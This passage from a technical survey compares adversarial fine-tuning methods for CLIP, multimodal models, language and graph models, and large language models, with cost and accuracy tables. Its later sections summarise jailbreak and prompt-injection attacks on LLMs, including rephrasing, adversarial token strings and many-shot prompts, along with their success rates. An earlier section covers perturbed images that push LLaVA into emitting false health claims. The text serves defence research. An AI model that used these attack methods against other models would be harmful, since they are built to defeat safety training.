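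*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adopted the new recipe for all its TeCoA experiments. It is unclear whether the longer attack helped, because the new recipe also changed the optimiser. Schlarmann and colleagues chose ten steps because they thought a short run might need a stronger attack, and they did not vary the number when tuning the recipe. Two epochs with two steps would take only six epoch-equivalents. That would be worth trying, since a third attack step added only 0.2 points in AdvXL's fine-tuning, although AdvXL's networks were already partly robust when fine-tuning began.

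### FARE and the original image vectors

Schlarmann and colleagues argue that TeCoA's loss has two weaknesses. It uses only the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so fine-tuning can distort how images match any other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the image vector, so that length can change arbitrarily. This does not affect zero-shot classification, but it can affect systems such as LLaVA, which feed CLIP's image features into a language model without rescaling them.

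Their method, FARE, avoids both problems by using the original CLIP encoder φ₀ as the target:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The attack searches for the perturbed image z whose vector is furthest from the clean image's original vector, and training reduces that distance. The clean image is itself an allowed choice of z, so a small loss also guarantees that clean vectors have barely moved. FARE uses no labels or text, so it could train on any collection of images.

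Staying close to the original vectors also preserves the zero-shot scores. For any text t, Schlarmann and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi_0(x)\|_2,\,\|\phi(x)\|_2\big)}$$

The bound covers every possible class name, including those not considered during training, whereas TeCoA provides no such guarantee. On clean ImageNet images, TeCoA training at 4/255 moved the vectors by an average squared distance of 292.7, while FARE moved them by 47.6.

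FARE's attack takes the same number of passes as TeCoA's, but FARE also needs one forward pass per minibatch through the original encoder, which raises the total from 22 to about 23 epoch-equivalents. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. A count of passes agrees: 11 passes over 2.56 million images make about 28 million image passes, compared with 12.8 billion in pretraining. But ViT-L/14 needs roughly 20 times as much computation per image as a ResNet-50, so 22 epoch-equivalents on ViT-L/14 take more computation than 180 on the ResNet-50.

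#### Zero-shot accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with both methods and tested it with two attacks from AutoAttack on 1,000 images per dataset. The zero-shot columns are averages over 13 datasets:

| Image encoder | ImageNet, 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
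| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE keeps about seven points more clean zero-shot accuracy than TeCoA at either training perturbation budget. The robustness results are more mixed. TeCoA is much more robust on ImageNet, where it trained with labels. When both are trained at 2/255, TeCoA is also 6.5 points more robust than FARE on zero-shot classification under attacks at 4/255.

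FARE's lead of half a point in the last column comes almost entirely from one dataset, PCAM, which has two classes of tissue images. The original CLIP scores 52.0% on it, hardly better than guessing. FARE scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which would fit a classifier that assigns nearly every image to the same class. Without PCAM, the two methods average 31.0% and 30.9%. FARE's advantage is therefore its higher clean accuracy, since the two methods are about equally robust at 4/255.

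Hardening CLIP with FARE reduced average clean accuracy by 6.1 points at 2/255 and 12.0 points at 4/255. The losses varied widely across datasets. On OxfordPets, training at 4/255 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 87.1%. On satellite images from EuroSAT, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, and TeCoA did little better with 22.5%. An average over many datasets is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on images unlike ImageNet's.

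### Multimodal models with a hardened encoder

A multimodal model can take over a hardened encoder without any further training. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo and left the rest of each system unchanged. The caption scores below measure agreement with captions written by people, on a scale that can exceed 100. They come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and VQAv2 tests answers to questions about images. All figures are for LLaVA with seven billion weights:

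| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE again does better mainly on clean images. It is much harder to fool than the original model, but its caption score still drops by 60% under attack, so it is far from reliable.

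Attacks that aim for one exact sentence were much less successful against the adversarially trained encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps per image to try to make LLaVA output one of six chosen texts, including false health claims and a link to a website. They succeeded on all 150 images with the original encoder, even at 2/255. At 4/255, they failed on all 150 when the encoder had been trained at that budget with either method. A 500-step attack at 2/255 succeeded on only 59.3% of images with the original encoder, so a shorter test would have made even an unprotected model look partly robust.

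Images perturbed using the original CLIP also had little effect on models with hardened encoders. This is a weaker test, because results from Awad and colleagues on classifiers suggest that an attacker would probably do better by using a hardened encoder to perturb the images.

The hardened encoders made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object is present in an image. Its average score fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE at 4/255 and to 72.2 with TeCoA. Accuracy on science questions fell less, from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE and 59.9% with TeCoA. But the encoders gave some protection against images designed to make LLaVA follow harmful requests. At 16/255, these images led to harmful answers to 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 15 with FARE, close to the 13 without any attack. Schlarmann and colleagues caution that better attacks may reduce this benefit.

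### Cheaper and less damaging variants of CLIP fine-tuning

Many later methods keep the multi-step attack and try to preserve more of what CLIP has learned. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, warned that adversarial training applied directly to CLIP may overfit. Their method, PMG-AFT, penalizes predictions that differ from those of the original model. AdvFLYP, as described in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), trains on captioned web images and matches both the predictions and the image vectors of the original model. The 2026 paper's own method limits how far each image's vector may drift, based on how the text encoder responds around it. These additions improve the result but need extra computation per minibatch.

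Using one encoder for many tasks saves more computation. Following FARE, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and puts it into LLaVA, because separate adversarial fine-tuning for every task would take too much computation.

#### Prompt tuning with few images

Prompt tuning leaves the encoders unchanged and trains a few extra input vectors. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024), these vectors replace words such as "A photo of a" before the class name and are trained on adversarial images. The attack still needs gradients through the whole image encoder, so prompt tuning, like adapters, saves little time per image. It can save a lot of time by needing fewer images. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) used 16 images from each ImageNet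 class, or 16,000 in total, so one epoch takes about an eightieth of the passes of a full ImageNet epoch. It claims zero-shot robustness comparable to that of earlier methods.

*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) warns that a model tuned on so few adversarial examples can overfit to them, which lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images outside the training set. Its method, CAPT, adjusts inputs to both encoders and uses the original CLIP to keep predictions consistent.

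Text prompts change only the class vectors, so they can't stop an attack from moving the image vector. At 4/255, an attack moved the original CLIP's image vectors by an average squared distance of 903.8, compared with 81.9 after FARE training. Text prompts can do little about such a large shift, so they probably work best with an image encoder that is already robust. Mao and colleagues found that fine-tuning the image encoder worked better than adding prompts to its input when the loss used text, but worse when it did not.

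#### Changing part of the encoder

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that robustness and clean accuracy depend partly on layers at different depths of an adversarially fine-tuned encoder. If so, changing every layer may reduce clean accuracy without adding much robustness. The paper's method, R-Adapt, uses this separation to adapt the model with few changes. The paper reports state-of-the-art robustness on 18 datasets with little loss of clean performance, and extends the method to LLaVA.

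Zhao and Bagchi found that adapters beat full fine-tuning on both clean and attacked images, which also supports changing only part of a network. However, their saving came mostly from the one-step attack, and they started from a robust network, whereas CLIP has no initial robustness. TeCoA and FARE both used multi-step attacks. Two epochs of FGSM fine-tuning on ImageNet would take four epoch-equivalents, so testing directly whether CLIP collapses would need less than a fifth of the computation of the usual recipe.

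## Gradient reuse in language, graph and recognition models (2019–2026)

Making CLIP robust to attacks lowers its accuracy on clean images, but adversarial training can improve a language model's accuracy on unattacked text. From 2019, several groups used adversarial perturbations mainly for this purpose, as a form of data augmentation. They borrowed gradient reuse from Free-m, but while Free-m updates the weights after every pass, most of them accumulated the weight gradients over several passes and then made a single update.

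### FreeLB

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. *FreeLB* perturbs these vectors, so it doesn't have to find a real sentence that fools the model. For a minibatch with embeddings X, training goes through these steps:

1. Start from a small random perturbation δ₀.
2. Run K forward and backward passes. Each pass adds its weight gradient to a running total and moves δ a fixed distance along its own gradient, staying within a limit on the total length of δ.
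3. Update the weights once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, X+\delta_t,\, y)$$

FreeLB keeps the weights fixed during the search, which avoids Free-m's problem of using perturbations computed for older weights. But K passes produce one weight update instead of K, and FreeLB doesn't cut the number of epochs to compensate, so it needs about K times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. It saves only one pass out of K + 1 compared with PGD-K. The main benefit of reusing the gradients is that each update covers random noise, weak perturbations and stronger ones, as if the minibatch were K times as large.

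Many language models also train with dropout, which switches off a random set of units in each pass. If this set changes between steps, each step attacks a slightly different network, so FreeLB keeps the same units off for all K passes. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, this raised RoBERTa-large's score from 69.31 to 71.12. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 67.57, so about half of FreeLB's gain over it came from fixing the dropout.

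On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. With FreeLB, an ensemble of seven RoBERTa-large models per task reached 88.8, compared with a published 88.5. FreeLB also beat PGD and free training on the development sets when all three used the same step size and number of steps. Some of the larger gains were on very small datasets. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 85.61% to 88.13%, a difference of only about seven correct answers.

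The paper also used 2,000 PGD steps to search for the largest increase in loss near each development example. On CoLA, the median increase was 0.00014 after FreeLB, 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0128 after PGD training. FreeLB therefore made the loss smoother around the embeddings, but this doesn't show that the model would resist an attacker who rewrites the text.

### VILLA

In *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied FreeLB's update to models that answer questions about images. Their method, VILLA, perturbs either the word embeddings or the features that an object detector extracted from the image. It also penalises differences between the model's outputs with and without the perturbation.

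The researchers applied VILLA to UNITER, a leading model at the time, usually with K = 3, and estimated that it takes K times as much computation as ordinary training. The algorithm as written needs more, because each step runs the model on the clean input, on perturbed image features and on perturbed text, for up to nine passes per minibatch. For the larger UNITER, they saved time by using adversarial training only for the last 75,000 of 500,000 pretraining steps. By their estimate, pretraining then takes 1.3 times as long as usual instead of three times.

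The larger model's accuracy rose from 74.02% to 74.87% on visual question answering and from 62.8% to 65.7% on a harder test of commonsense reasoning. With the smaller UNITER, adversarial pretraining alone raised the average over six tasks by 0.51 points, adversarial fine-tuning alone by 0.82, and both together by 1.15. Fine-tuning is therefore the better place to start when computation is limited.

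Perturbing only one kind of input would save more computation. On commonsense reasoning, the smaller model scored 59.67% with perturbed text, 59.68% with perturbed image features and 59.75% with both. The larger model gained about half a point from perturbing both.

### FLAG

Graph neural networks make predictions about the nodes of a network, such as products linked by shared purchases, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced FLAG, which perturbs these features and leaves the links unchanged. FLAG uses FreeLB's accumulated update with three steps, but moves the perturbation along the sign of the gradient and sets no separate limit on its size. It needs three passes per minibatch, while the PGD training it was compared with needs nine, eight for the attack steps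 and one for the weights.

| Training | Passes per minibatch | Product classification, accuracy | Drug interactions, share of true links ranked highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 79.45% | 53.90% |
| PGD, 8 steps | 9 | 80.96% | 62.02% |
| Free training, 8 steps | 8 | 79.42% | 58.61% |
| FLAG | 3 | 81.76% | 63.31% |
| FLAG with fewer epochs | 3 | 80.64% | – |

Most of FLAG's saving over this version of PGD comes from taking fewer steps, since reusing gradients saves only one pass. Kong and colleagues attribute free training's weak results to its out-of-date perturbations, but free training also used more steps than FLAG, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The results for drug interactions varied by about six points between runs, too much to tell whether FLAG or PGD did better.

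The last row comes closest to a gain without extra computation. With fewer epochs, FLAG took 91 minutes, compared with 88 for ordinary training, and kept about half of its advantage on product classification.

FLAG doesn't help on every graph. It lowered the scores of two networks by 0.8 and 1.1 points on a protein dataset without node features, where Kong and colleagues used averages of the link features instead. They suspect that adversarial training helps when features are discrete, like the presence or absence of a word, and harms accuracy when they are continuous. In a small experiment on a citation graph, FGSM perturbations improved accuracy with the original discrete features but reduced it after they added enough random noise to make the features continuous. This could explain why text models often benefit and image classifiers usually don't, though Kong and colleagues acknowledge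 having no theory for it.

### Fast AdvProp

Adversarial examples can also improve accuracy on photographs if the network normalizes them separately from clean images. AdvProp (2020) uses one set of batch-normalization layers for clean images and another for perturbed ones, because their activation statistics differ. Its standard version takes five attack steps and then trains on the clean and perturbed copies of each image, for a total of seven passes per image.

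Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, reduced the attack to one step and applied it to only a fifth of the images. If p is the share of attacked images and K the number of steps, one epoch takes

$$(1-p) + p(K+1) = 1 + pK$$

epoch-equivalents. With p = 0.2 and K = 1, this is 1.2, and shortening training from 105 epochs to 87 brings the total back to that of ordinary training. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a separate error score for images damaged by blur, noise and similar effects:

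| Training | Compute | Clean accuracy | Error on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, 5 steps | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, 1 step | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, 1 step, a fifth of images | 1.2 | 76.6% | 56.8 |
| AdvProp, 1 step, 35 epochs | 1 | 73.9% | 59.6 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4 |

Nearly all the saving comes from taking fewer steps and attacking fewer images. Here, reusing gradients lets the attack's pass on noisy images also contribute to the weight update, without reducing the number of passes. This may help make up for the shorter schedule.

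Fast AdvProp raises clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, and a ResNet-101 gained nothing. Its improvement on damaged images is more consistent, at two to three points for each of three network sizes. Full AdvProp is better on both measures, so Fast AdvProp gives up much of the original benefit to avoid extra computation.

Reusing gradients also caused a failure that resembles catastrophic overfitting. Training accuracy reached 88.0% on perturbed images but 73.3% on clean ones. Mei and colleagues traced this to batch normalization, which computes its statistics over the whole minibatch and so lets information pass between images. Shuffling the perturbed images across graphics cards before the second pass fixed the problem and raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%. A random start made almost no difference.

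### Attacking embeddings instead of tokens

Later work on large language models returned to robustness. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get around the refusals by rephrasing a request or adding a specially chosen string of tokens. These strings are hard to use in adversarial training because tokens are discrete, so finding an effective string requires testing many candidate replacements. R2D2, a 2024 method, tests 513 candidates in each of five steps, which takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes per training example.

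Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturb the embeddings with ten gradient steps, which take ten forward and ten backward passes. The attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes an unwanted answer ŷ more likely. Training then lowers

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)$$

where x is the request, y is a refusal and f gives the probability of an answer. Their method CAT adds ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. A second version, CAPO, needs no such data because it measures the probabilities relative to those of the original model.

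| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacked examples in the whole run | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Total passes | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |

CAPO's claimed 299-fold saving has two sources. A factor of about 108, which includes the passes for the weight update, comes from using a space that takes less compute to attack, and the remaining factor of 2.8 comes from attacking fewer examples. CAT uses about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but a factor of ten comes from attacking fewer examples. Neither CAPO nor CAT reuses the attack's gradients to update the weights.

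#### How much robustness carries over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests. For Mistral-7B, CAT reduced the success rate of a token-search attack from 87.5% to 17.5%, but reduced that of an attack that rewrites the whole prompt only from 90% to 77.5%. CAPO made the smaller Phi-3-Mini resist all three main attacks on every request, though a fourth attack, which puts many examples in the prompt, succeeded on 17.5%. The models also lost some general ability. For example, Mistral-7B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 54.3% to 50.7%.

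The same training without perturbations brought almost no robustness, but one attack step may be enough. On the two-billion-weight Gemma, one-step CAPO reduced the success of token search by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, though it lost slightly more general ability. Using one step reduces training from about 12 gradient passes per example to three. Xhonneux and colleagues call the result preliminary. They tested the one-step model against only one attack, which is weak evidence that it avoids catastrophic overfitting.

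They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under token search. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only four models, all versions of Gemma. *FreeLB*'s description of an embedding attack as strictly stronger than one limited to real text holds only if the allowed perturbations are large enough to reach the embeddings of other words. An attacker who rewrites or lengthens a prompt can easily go beyond the small region used in training.

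*MixAT* (2025) confirmed this weakness with a broader test, which counts a defence as failing on a request if any of several attacks succeeds. On Zephyr-7B, CAT failed on 67.5–70% of requests, while R2D2 and training on rephrased requests alone each failed on 77.5%. R2D2 trains on actual token strings and takes far more computation than CAT, but it did not protect the model better overall.

Combining embedding perturbations with rephrased requests worked much better. MixAT prepares the rephrasings with little computation and then perturbs their embeddings, which reduced the failure rate to 15%. Its reported runtime is comparable to that of embedding methods. Adding token-search examples lowered the rate to 7.5% but took eight times the computation. MixAT also did less damage to normal use than CAT. On harmless requests that look suspicious, MixAT scored 74%, compared with about 50% for CAT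 and 98.8% for the undefended model.

#### Later developments

Other methods perturb the model's internal activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri and Guo, 2024) reports better protection than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less compute. This saving also comes from replacing token search with gradient steps. In the MixAT tests, however, results varied widely between versions of the trained model. For Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests with the released model and 67.5% with a retrained one.

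*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain why robustness to embedding perturbations carries over to tokens, and derives an extra penalty from its theory. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) weights training examples unequally. Both change the training objective but still search for perturbations in embedding space, which takes less compute.

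Training with embedding attacks does not always justify the computation, even when that computation is reduced. *SecPO* (2026) tested it as a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. Across six configurations on Llama-3.1-8B, which varied the position of the perturbation and the amount of search, prompt injections succeeded 2.2–7.0% of the time. Training on a fixed set of text attacks, which needs no inner loop, lowered the rate to 1.8%.
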